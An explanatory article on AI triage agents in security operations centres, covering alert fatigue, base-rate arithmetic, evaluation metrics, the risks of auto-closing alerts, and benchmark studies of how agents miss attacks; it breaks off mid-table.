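# Human oversight and explainability of AI triage agents in security operations centres

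## What does a security operations centre do, and what does an AI triage agent do in it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. It works from records of logins, network connections, running programs and emails. There are far more of these than people could read, so detection tools scan them and raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Someone must then triage each alert, which means deciding whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for a deeper look. Software companies now sell AI triage agents, which run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A triage agent queries the organisation's security tools about an alert and proposes a verdict, and some agents also close the alert themselves.

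Triage is only part of a SOC's work. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, also lists threat intelligence, vulnerability management and maintaining the SOC's own tools. According to the guide, there are thousands of SOCs worldwide and no two are organised exactly alike, so what follows describes a typical one.

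### From detection rule to closed ticket

Suppose an account on a company's web server fails to log in 286 times within half an hour. The server logs each failure, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform collects that log along with those of firewalls, laptops and other machines. The SIEM then applies rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity to the collected logs, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains. One rule counts failed logins. When the account exceeds the limit, the rule adds an alert to the queue, often with a ticket that records who is handling it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the American standards institute, suggests opening such tickets automatically for certain types of alert.

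The alert contains little more than a rule name, a time, a machine and an account. Enrichment adds context before the alert is judged: what the server does, who owns the account, where the attempts came from and whether a later one succeeded. Some of this context comes from inventories of the organisation's equipment, and some from endpoint detection and response tools, which are programs on laptops and servers that record what runs there. According to MITRE, specialists generally find such endpoint data more informative than network traffic for confirming an intrusion.

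Repeated failed logins may come from a backup script retrying an expired password or from somebody guessing passwords. If the script caused them, the alert is a benign trigger, because the rule worked correctly but the activity is legitimate. The log lines can look much the same in both cases. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that an analyst can dismiss a benign trigger only after checking the local context.

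A tier-1 analyst usually does this check. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders. If the tier-1 analyst finds the backup script, they note the reason and close the ticket. If they find password guessing, they escalate to tier 2, where a colleague may declare an incident, reset the password and cut the server off from the network. Unlike an escalated alert, a closed one may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. If there is an attack behind it, the attack then continues.

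### A playbook, a chat assistant and an agent

SOCs automated parts of this routine before they had language models. A security orchestration, automation and response platform (SOAR) runs playbooks, which are sequences of steps that someone wrote in advance for one kind of event. A playbook for failed logins might look up the server's owner, compare the source address with a list of known attackers and lock the account if it finds a match. Anyone can read the playbook and know what it will do. But if its writer never thought of backup scripts with expired passwords, the playbook will not check for one. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* says that fixed logic handles missing information and partial failures badly. This is hard to dispute, although Google has an interest in saying it, because the document is documentation for a product that puts AI agents into playbooks.

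With a chat assistant, the analyst still runs the investigation. They paste log lines into a window, ask what the lines mean, and decide what to do. The assistant receives the failed logins only if the analyst has already found them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting low-level data and wording technical messages, and made the decisions themselves.

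A triage agent chooses what to look for. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a simple version on the logs that contain the 286 failures. The alert read only "Suspicious behaviour", which is vaguer than a login rule would produce. The model received this alert and an overview of the network log, which listed event counts, the most frequent alert signatures and the busiest addresses. It then chose up to four ready-made queries, could write one more itself, and chose keywords for a search of the server's text logs. Ordinary code ran these searches. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third either returned a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round. In the published example, the summary showed 286 failures for a single user from a single address. The verdict was malicious, and the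 model advised resetting the password.

The team ran four small models on the attack logs. With the searches, each model recognised the attack in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs. With only the alert and the overview, they never recognised it in 400 runs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the overview covered only the network log and did not show the failed logins. But the models were the same both times, so the comparison does show that the gain came from fetching evidence. The test used only one attack and one invented alert, so it is weak evidence about a working SOC. Even in this test, seven of the 400 investigations ended in "benign", the verdict that would close the alert.

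### Four degrees of delegation

Products sold for triage vary widely in how much of the work they do. A useful way to compare them is by whether they gather evidence, recommend a verdict, close the alert or act on systems.

An agent that only gathers evidence does the enrichment, giving the analyst the server's owner, the source address and the number of failures. An agent that recommends also gives a verdict, which the analyst can accept or reject. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a recommending agent that runs and refines its own searches, works out which program started which, and labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and suggested next steps. The agent takes 60 seconds on average.

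Microsoft sells an agent that also closes alerts. It starts when an alert of a supported type appears in Microsoft Defender. If it judges the alert to be a false alarm, it classifies it as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the threat to be real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It attaches an explanation in both cases, and analysts can change the classification, but they see resolved alerts only if they go back to look. Closing an alert without human review is called auto-closure, and most of the difficulties with triage agents stem from it.

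Acting on systems means isolating the web server or blocking the account. Google Cloud gives a sample playbook with three branches after the agent's verdict. A true positive leads to steps such as isolating the machine, a false positive with high confidence is closed, and a less confident false positive goes to an analyst. Elsewhere, the same agent only makes recommendations. How much a SOC has delegated therefore depends on how it has set the agent up, and can't be judged from the product's name or from general assurances. Google Cloud promises in *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* to keep people in the loop for final decisions, yet in the sample playbook nobody reviews the confident closures.

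Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) put delegation on a single scale in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*. Their levels, an idea borrowed from driving automation, run from level 0, where analysts do everything by hand, to level 4, where they mostly audit and set policy. They define human involvement as one minus the system's autonomy. That definition cannot describe an installation that closes alerts entirely alone but never touches a server. In their example of level 1, which they class as decision support, software scores alerts by severity and analysts review the high-severity ones. The example leaves open who reads the rest. If nobody does, the scoring effectively closes those alerts.

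The four degrees are also not ranked by danger. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and disrupt services. That fault is serious, but employees who cannot reach a server will report it, while no one will report an attack alert that an agent has closed.

### Counting what the agent gets right and wrong

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are related to attacks. Its agent escalates 1,000 alerts, including 9 of the 10 related to attacks, and closes the other 9,000.

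| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 9 true positives | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Harmless | 991 false positives | 8,999 true negatives | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means that the agent treated the alert as an attack, and "true" and "false" mean that the agent was right or wrong. A false negative is therefore a missed attack. The measures below follow the definitions of Tsegai and colleagues. For comparison, the table also shows the average results for a SOC that escalates 1,000 alerts at random, and the results for one that closes every alert.

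| Measure | Calculation | Agent | Random 1,000 | Close everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | attack alerts escalated ÷ all attack alerts | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Precision | attack alerts escalated ÷ all escalated | 0.9% | 0.1% | undefined |
| Investigation load | all escalated ÷ all alerts | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Negative predictive value | harmless alerts closed ÷ all closed | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
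| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all alerts | 90.1% | 89.9% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is useless here because an agent that closes every alert scores best. Negative predictive value, the share of closures that are correct, is more misleading because it sounds like what a SOC wants to know. The agent's closures are 99.99% correct, but it still closes one attack alert every day, and closing alerts at random would be 99.9% correct. Investigation load is also misleading on its own. Of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues first compared, the one with the lowest load, 8.5%, closed 54.2% of the attack-related alerts. Conversely, *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate incidents, notes that an agent could detect every attack by calling every alert real, but would then have no practical value.

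The imaginary agent detects 90% of real attacks and rejects 90% of harmless alerts, which is rather good by human standards. *SIR-Bench* estimates that tier-2 analysts detect roughly 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of harmless alerts. A single intrusion can set off many alerts, and one escalation may be enough for an analyst to find it, so one closed attack alert a day does not mean one successful break-in a day. But if the closed alert was the only one, the intruder stays inside. *SIR-Bench* therefore weights a missed attack more heavily than a false alarm, which takes up an analyst's time.

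In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts of a working SOC. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which reports their figures, the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, 27% came from attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% were benign triggers. That share of true attacks is a tenth of the 0.1% (ten alerts in 10,000) assumed here, but if failed attempts also count as attack-related, more than a quarter of the alerts are positives. The benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues includes an attacker's early probing of web servers, and 225 of its 1,247 alerts are attack-related. Recall figures from evaluations that define positives differently are not comparable.

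All these measures also cover only existing alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "false negative" for an attack that triggers no alert because the rules are not sensitive enough or the logs are incomplete. Such an attack is not among the 10,000, so even an agent with perfect recall would miss it.

The value of a triage agent depends on whether it saves work and whether anyone would notice its mistakes. A falling investigation load can overstate the work saved. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* makes a typical claim in its title. At 30 minutes each, 10,000 alerts a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Few SOCs can have that many staff, so most of the hours "saved" are hours nobody would have worked. The 1,000 escalated alerts still need 500 hours a day at the same pace.

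An AI triage agent's missed attacks are harder to count than its false positives. Analysts see the 991 false positives every day and can complain about them, but the missed attack sits among 8,999 correct closures and carries the same label. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners about language models. The practitioners blamed the tools' limitations less on the models than on their SOCs' readiness and on human factors that drive over-reliance. Published figures do not help much. TechInformed observed that Google disclosed how many alerts its agent had handled and how much time it claimed to save, but gave no false-positive rates. A customer could at least work out those rates from the escalated alerts. To count missed attacks, someone has to reopen closed alerts, which a SOC buys the agent largely to avoid reading.

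## What is alert fatigue, and does curing it take an AI agent?

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that comes from handling many alerts of which few matter. People use the phrase for three different problems. A SOC may receive more alerts than its staff have time to read. Analysts may stop believing alerts after hundreds of false alarms. And people tend to overlook things that rarely turn up, even when they have time and trust the tool. Hiring more analysts eases the shortage of time but doesn't restore trust in alerts that analysts have learned to ignore.

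Ndichu and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody reaches a decision on, the false-positive rate, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. A SOC can count undecided alerts from its own tickets. The fall in accuracy is harder to establish, and they cite only analysts' impressions and practitioner reports as evidence for it.

### Why most alarms are false

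False alarms outnumber real ones largely because attacks are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, demonstrated this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

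Here P(I) is the base rate, meaning how common intrusions are. P(A | I) is the share of intrusions the detector catches, and P(A | not I) is the share of harmless activity it flags.

Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 0.002% of the records belong to an intrusion. Suppose the detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000. That adds about 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of the alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% are real. The share of real alarms depends much less on how many of the 20 records the detector catches. If it catches 70% of them at the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real.

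Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the person who receives them. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. A security officer would then learn to ignore the alarms even if there were few enough to investigate every one. Axelsson cites old security lore that the best time for a burglar to tamper with a building's alarm is during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms.

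The same arithmetic applies to a triage agent. Yang and colleagues found that one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. At that base rate, an agent that judged 99% of attack alerts and 99% of harmless alerts correctly would escalate about 100 harmless alerts for each one from a successful attack. The queue would be about a hundred times shorter, but 99% of the escalated alerts would still be false alarms. The base rate is much less of an obstacle if the SOC also counts failed attempts as attacks.

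### Why people miss rare attacks

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this with simulated clerical work in *Hacking The Human*. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1% (about three emails), 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. The task was office email, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of attacks a trained analyst would miss.

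Sawyer and Hancock draw from this a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss those that remain. That fits an email filter, which removes attacks before people see them. A triage agent that closes harmless alerts instead raises the share of attacks among the alerts it escalates. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, attacks make up 0.1% of the original queue and 0.9% of the escalated one, so analysts should become somewhat better at recognising them, unless automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output) cancels the gain. But the 9,000 closed alerts contain only one attack, so anyone who rechecks them is looking for something even rarer than in the original queue, where people already do badly.

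### What analysts say and what the logs show

Most field evidence on alert fatigue comes from interviews. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in the United Kingdom. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. When the interviewers asked about such figures, they found that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers. The sample was not random, since senior managers passed on the survey and helped arrange the interviews.

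One interviewee had a customer who sells a product called a drop table, apparently a fold-down side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alert for a database attack. The SOC cannot switch off the detection rule, because a real attack would contain the same words.

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict all this. Of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed, 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint, raised by 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, was that they could not see which devices were on the network. The disagreement may be partly about words, since someone who reserves "false positive" for a faulty tool will not count the drop table. The complaint about visibility also concerns much the same difficulty, because an analyst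 can't recognise legitimate activity on a machine that nobody has documented. Kokulu and colleagues list poor visibility among the causes of false positives.

Alert logs avoid the problem of wording. Yang and colleagues studied a research centre whose SOC has nine members. Even after automatic blocking had dealt with 45% of the network alerts, about 13,800 a day remained. Reading them at one minute each would take 229 hours, so analysts are short of time however they feel about it. Known successful attacks were also rare. Over 578 days, the researchers could tie 1,114 alerts to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from a single break-in. The other 13 came from two more attacks, each lasting one day. On the remaining 575 days, none of the network alerts came from a known successful attack.

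The break-in began at 03:42 one morning in November 2021, when an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. Two minutes later the server began to scan outside machines and the first alert appeared. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and immediately cut the server off. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine there produced 0.14 in four hours. Distrust is unlikely to explain the delay, because the analyst acted so quickly. The SOC has fewer people available at night, and across two decades of incidents its staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

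Relieving alert fatigue would not have exposed every attack. The network monitor raised no relevant alert for four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and the SOC learned of those four from account owners or other sources.

Studies of burnout are harder to interpret because alerts are only one possible cause. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Sundaramurthy and colleagues had attributed analysts' burnout in earlier fieldwork to managerial problems, such as how SOCs assess performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by the tickets they close, which would encourage them to close tickets hastily even when the queue is short.

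In a 2021 Ponemon Institute survey of more than 1,000 security professionals, over 70% of SOC staff rated their "pain" at seven or more out of ten, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Operations Center (SOC) Performance Falling Short* (2021). But more than 60% also named "turf and silo" issues between departments as a primary barrier to success. In a 2022 survey on cloud alerts reported by Security Magazine, 62% said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey by Vectra in which practitioners blamed false positives for burnout and for letting real threats through. Vectra sells threat-detection software as a solution to this problem. Industry surveys like these are decent evidence that SOC staff are unhappy, but they can't reliably show how many attacks staff miss.

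### Two breaches

The standard example of a missed attack is the 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer. Months earlier, Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector. It flagged the attackers' malware, and a security team in Bangalore alerted the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

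The reason the Minneapolis team did nothing is less certain than retellings suggest. Alahmadi and colleagues think the team may have been sceptical of the new tool, while Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown. Too many alerts cannot be the whole explanation, because the Bangalore team had read this one and escalated it. A triage agent that did the Bangalore team's work perfectly would have sent the same alarm to the same people.

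In the 2023 breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, attackers tampered with the company's desktop app. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the breach to show why a fast AI verdict needs stronger evidence behind it. An alert about a program that a company deliberately installed from its maker looks much like a benign trigger. A tired analyst might dismiss it, and so might an agent that has learned to treat known software as safe.

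### Fewer alerts without an agent

SOCs had ways to shorten the queue before language models existed. The simplest is to tune the rules, by making a noisy rule more specific, adding an exception or switching it off. At the research centre, logging failures accounted for 2.6 million of 14.4 million alerts, and a simple filter can remove those without anyone inspecting them. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off another 2.7 million, which Yang and colleagues identified from the firms' known addresses. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. A better list of exceptions would fix that, with little analysis by a person or an AI.

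Tuning can also hide attacks. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that eliminating every false positive would be possible, but would mean missing real incidents. *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews with 17 people who write or manage detection rules, found that SOCs have little protection against this. Sixteen judged a rule by its false positives and only three by the attacks it missed. Their SOCs had barely any process for learning from missed attacks. None of the 17 named replacing rules with AI as an important improvement to their work, but the interviews ended in March 2022, before today's agents existed.

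Grouping reduces the queue by merging related alerts into one. If an attacker scans 200 machines, the analyst sees one alert instead of 200. Merging also loses detail. At the research centre, merged alerts for scans omitted the list of targets, and only 52% of all alerts still identified a victim. The researchers had to identify the other victims from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

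Risk-based alerting scores an alert by what else is happening on the same machine or account. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic each mean little alone. If all three occur on one machine within a day, malware may have got in and begun to send data out. Usually, an analyst sees an alert only when the combined score exceeds a threshold. The method needs no training data, and anyone can read the formula. Some SOCs report large gains, in one case 80% fewer alerts, but the evidence is anecdotal.

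The first systematic test appeared in September 2026. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, replaced the threshold with a ranking, so that analysts can start at the top and stop when their time runs out. They judged each ranking by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If one picks an attack-related alert and a harmless alert at random, the AUROC is the chance that the ranking places the attack-related one higher. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The score combines five assumptions about what attacks look like:

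| An alert is riskier if ... | Time window | Mean AUROC alone | Average weight in the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| its rule has a high severity level | none | 0.72 | 12% |
| many alerts occur close together | 1 minute | 0.81 | 24% |
| many different rules fire close together | 1 hour | 0.87 | 44% |
| its type is rare | 1 day | 0.48 | 10% |
| its type does not recur at regular intervals | 1 day | 0.57 | 10% |

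The team set the weights for each of eight datasets using the other seven, to avoid tuning them on the test data. The combined score reached a mean AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity, which many SOCs probably do already. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alerts were attack-related. An analyst who read only the top 10% by combined score would have seen 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. In another dataset, the top 10% contained 50 of 51 attack-related alerts, compared with about eight when ranking by severity. An ordinary desktop computer can score 35 million alerts a day this way.

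Those results are impressive for such simple arithmetic, but the best ones rely on alerts that arrive after the one being scored. With a one-hour window, that means waiting half an hour. When Uetz and colleagues allowed only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell to 0.75, hardly better than severity. A half-hour delay may be acceptable in a SOC that took three and a half hours to notice 1,100 alerts from one server, but less so against an attacker who steals what they want within minutes.

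The data are also easier to triage than a working SOC's alerts. Seven of the eight datasets come from test networks with simulated users, and the eighth combines a company's real activity with an attack that the researchers staged. Even in the dataset with the rarest attacks, about 0.5% of alerts were related to attacks, which is about fifty times the share of alerts from successful attacks at the research centre. Hired testers who deliberately set off many different rules would probably rank near the top. An attacker who knows the method could spread an attack's steps over a longer period than the windows cover, though one step often triggers several rules at once.

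A high AUROC does not remove Axelsson's problem either. The top 10% that contained 43 attack-related alerts also contained about 875 harmless ones, so 95% of the alerts the analyst reads are still false alarms. In each of these two datasets, one attack-related alert ranked below the top 10%, where the analyst would not have read it. No analysts took part in the study, and it is still unknown whether a better-sorted queue restores their trust or attention.

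A SOC can therefore relieve much of the pressure on its analysts' time without an agent. However, tuning, grouping and ranking do not investigate the alerts that remain. A risk score may show that failed logins on a server are unusual, but it cannot check whether a backup script has an expired password. An agent can, and such checks are most useful for benign triggers. Uetz and colleagues argue that methods based on language models should have to outperform risk-based alerting by enough to justify their extra cost. That is a fairer test than running an agent on an untuned queue, where much of the apparent saving may come from logging failures and forgotten scanners.

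## How does a triage agent reach a verdict, and why does it close real attacks?

A triage agent runs a search, reads the result, and then either searches again or gives a verdict. Many agents follow a version of this loop called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the model writes a brief thought before each search.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a suspected port scan, in which an attacker tries many of a machine's network ports to find out which services it runs. The model selects a recording of the network traffic and requests a program that lists its packets. The list shows one address trying port after port on another. Such output can be very long, so a separate call to the model summarises it piece by piece, and only the summary goes into the next round. The model gives its answer after several rounds.

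The model determines when the loop stops, and the stopping point varies between models. Eilertsen and colleagues tested their agent on the failed logins described earlier and on logs from a quiet half-hour on the same server, for which the right verdict was "benign". With identical instructions, Claude 3 Haiku closed 89 of 100 such benign alerts. GPT-5-mini closed none and labelled all 100 "uncertain", 98 of them after requesting a second round of searches. It had detected the attack in every run, but because it closed no benign alerts, it would have saved the analysts no work.

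The models differed even more when the team withheld the searches. In all 100 runs, GPT-5-mini then labelled everything uncertain and Gemma 3 labelled everything benign, including the attack. Although both models lacked the same evidence, GPT-5-mini would have sent the attack to an analyst, while Gemma 3 would have closed it.

### Splitting the work among several agents

A single model that plans the searches, reads the logs and gives the verdict must keep track of a lot of text. Some designs therefore divide the job among several "agents", which are usually separate calls to a language model with different instructions. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four roles. An orchestrator manages the process. A behaviour-analysis agent decides which of seven kinds of investigation suits the alert, such as one for a changed password or unusual file access. Evidence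 agents then run the checks for that kind. For example, if an account seems to have logged in from two distant places, they check whether the places are more than 500 miles apart and whether anyone could have made the journey in time. A reasoning agent combines the findings under a cautious rule that sends the alert to an analyst if any one investigation warrants escalation.

The team compared CORTEX with a single ReAct agent that had the same tools, using alerts from working SOCs. They report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

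F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

For alerts that needed action, F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But usage rose from 4,152 to 23,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per alert, and the median time rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

These figures don't show how many attacks CORTEX closed. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures, but their results tables omit it, and an F1 of 0.78 is compatible with any recall from 64% to 100%. The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret, because they compute it on the alerts that the agent judged harmless, and those cannot be false alarms. The dataset's correct answers come from completed SOC investigations, so if CORTEX closed an attack that the analysts had also overlooked, the closure would presumably count as correct. Four of the seven authors work for a security company,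 Fluency Security. The experiment is decent evidence that dividing the work improves overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the division makes closures safer.

### A benchmark that counts closed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, to count missed attacks directly. They took four days of logs from a test network whose creators had staged an attack and annotated its traces. They replayed the logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts as it would in a SOC. They then sampled 1,247 of these alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

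The agent receives one alert at a time, with no other context. It can fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine is which. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and cannot answer "uncertain".

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising the model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The counts below are calculated from the totals and scores they report.

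| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in the light of the last | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, after which the model criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
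| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, after which the model writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |

The forms of extra reasoning tested here did not help. The simplest method did best, though it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and missed the most attacks.

Most of the missed alerts were detectable, because 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one of the five methods. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did, much as CORTEX does with its investigations, would catch 88% of the attack alerts. It would also raise 143 false alarms and have to run five investigations of every alert.

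### How the agents went wrong

The transcripts of all 6,235 investigations show that ReAct and Direct-Prompt dismissed attack alerts far more often when none of their searches found a record. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search found a record and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty result means only that a particular search found nothing. If an agent looks for an attacker's address on the wrong machine, or over too short a period, it gets the same empty result as it would for a harmless visitor. None of the five methods checked whether the agent had searched in enough places. Further searching often led to worse verdicts. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

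This is a correlation, and attack alerts that leave few traces may simply be harder. But one comparison suggests that the searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often ended up with no records. However, only 211 of the 602 wrong closures across the five methods followed investigations that found nothing. In the other 391, the agent had found at least one record and still closed the alert.

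The habit of closing an alert when the investigation finds nothing is hard to notice because it is usually correct. Such investigations led to 937 correct closures and the 211 wrong ones, so closing the alert was right 82% of the time. In a SOC where attack alerts are much rarer than the 18% in this sample, the habit would appear correct almost every time.

Asking the model to check its own work did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed more real attacks, reducing correct escalations from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had retrieved no new records since its first verdict and was rereading the same evidence along with its own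 earlier argument.

The third problem is that the agents did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing should require more evidence, because nobody may look at a closed alert again. But the number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods found fewer records before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because most of the closed alerts were harmless, and harmless activity may leave less to find. Still, none of the methods required a fuller investigation before closing, and nothing in the results suggests that the model did one unprompted.

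### AIDA, step by step

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these three faults. It has four roles, three of which use a language model, and a shared record called the Investigation Ledger, where entries can be added but never overwritten.

The Strategist reads the alert and selects what evidence to request. It sends each request to the Executor, which is ordinary code. The Executor runs the search and records the outcome in the ledger as records found, nothing found, or search failed, so that an empty search can't be mistaken for a completed check or a failed search for an empty one. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a verdict, cite the supporting entries and state its confidence.

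The Adversary then examines that verdict. It is given the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, because the self-review results suggest that a model tends to make mistakes when it rereads its own argument. It may object that an entry contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.

Finally, the Judge checks the verdict and the objection against the ledger. It escalates a case only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity, and closes one only if there is an explanation of why the activity is harmless or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closure. If something important is missing, it names the gap and sends the case back to the Strategist, for up to three rounds in all.

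In one example, an alert reports a successful login to an employee's mailbox. The Strategist finds seven logins from the same internal address within three minutes and proposes escalation with 95% confidence, on the grounds that this is too fast for a person. The Adversary responds that the ledger contains no failed login and no external address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same traces. The Judge correctly closes the alert.

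On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1% of them. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were attack alerts. It ran about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,100 daily, compared with $160 for Direct-Prompt.

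The improvement is large, but the debate between the roles does not explain it. The Strategist's first verdicts had already reduced the number of missed attacks to seven, and no case went to a second round. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, all harmless ones that the Strategist would have escalated, as in the mailbox example. This cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught none of the missed attacks.

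A smaller experiment, on a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attack alerts, gave a consistent result. The Strategist working alone caught 50 of the attack alerts, and so did the full system. The Strategist used 6,737 tokens per alert, compared with 36,988 for the full system, but its precision was 91% instead of 98%.

The Strategist differs from the ordinary loop mostly in its instructions. Tsegai and colleagues told it that missing an attack is far worse than escalating a harmless alert. They also told it to try other search terms and time windows when a search came back empty, and not to take a lack of further traces as a sign of safety. The Executor also gave it tidier search results, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the instructions. If the instructions made most of the difference, a SOC could get most of the protection against missed attacks from a single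 agent with better instructions, and would need the Adversary and the Judge mainly to keep false alarms down.

### Two rules that beat the agents

AIDA's seven misses were all three alerts from scans of network services, three from scans of web servers, and one of the two for privilege escalation, the step in which an intruder gains administrator rights. This breakdown matters more than the overall rate, because an intruder who is gaining administrator rights has already got in, while a scan may not lead to a break-in. Three of the seven had log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the timestamp and process number, so no agent could have recognised them from the alert alone.

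The benchmark contains too few serious alerts to measure how well an agent handles them. Of its 225 attack alerts, 126 come from an attacker guessing the names of directories on a web server and 94 from scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Their distribution by detection rule is even more lopsided:

| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
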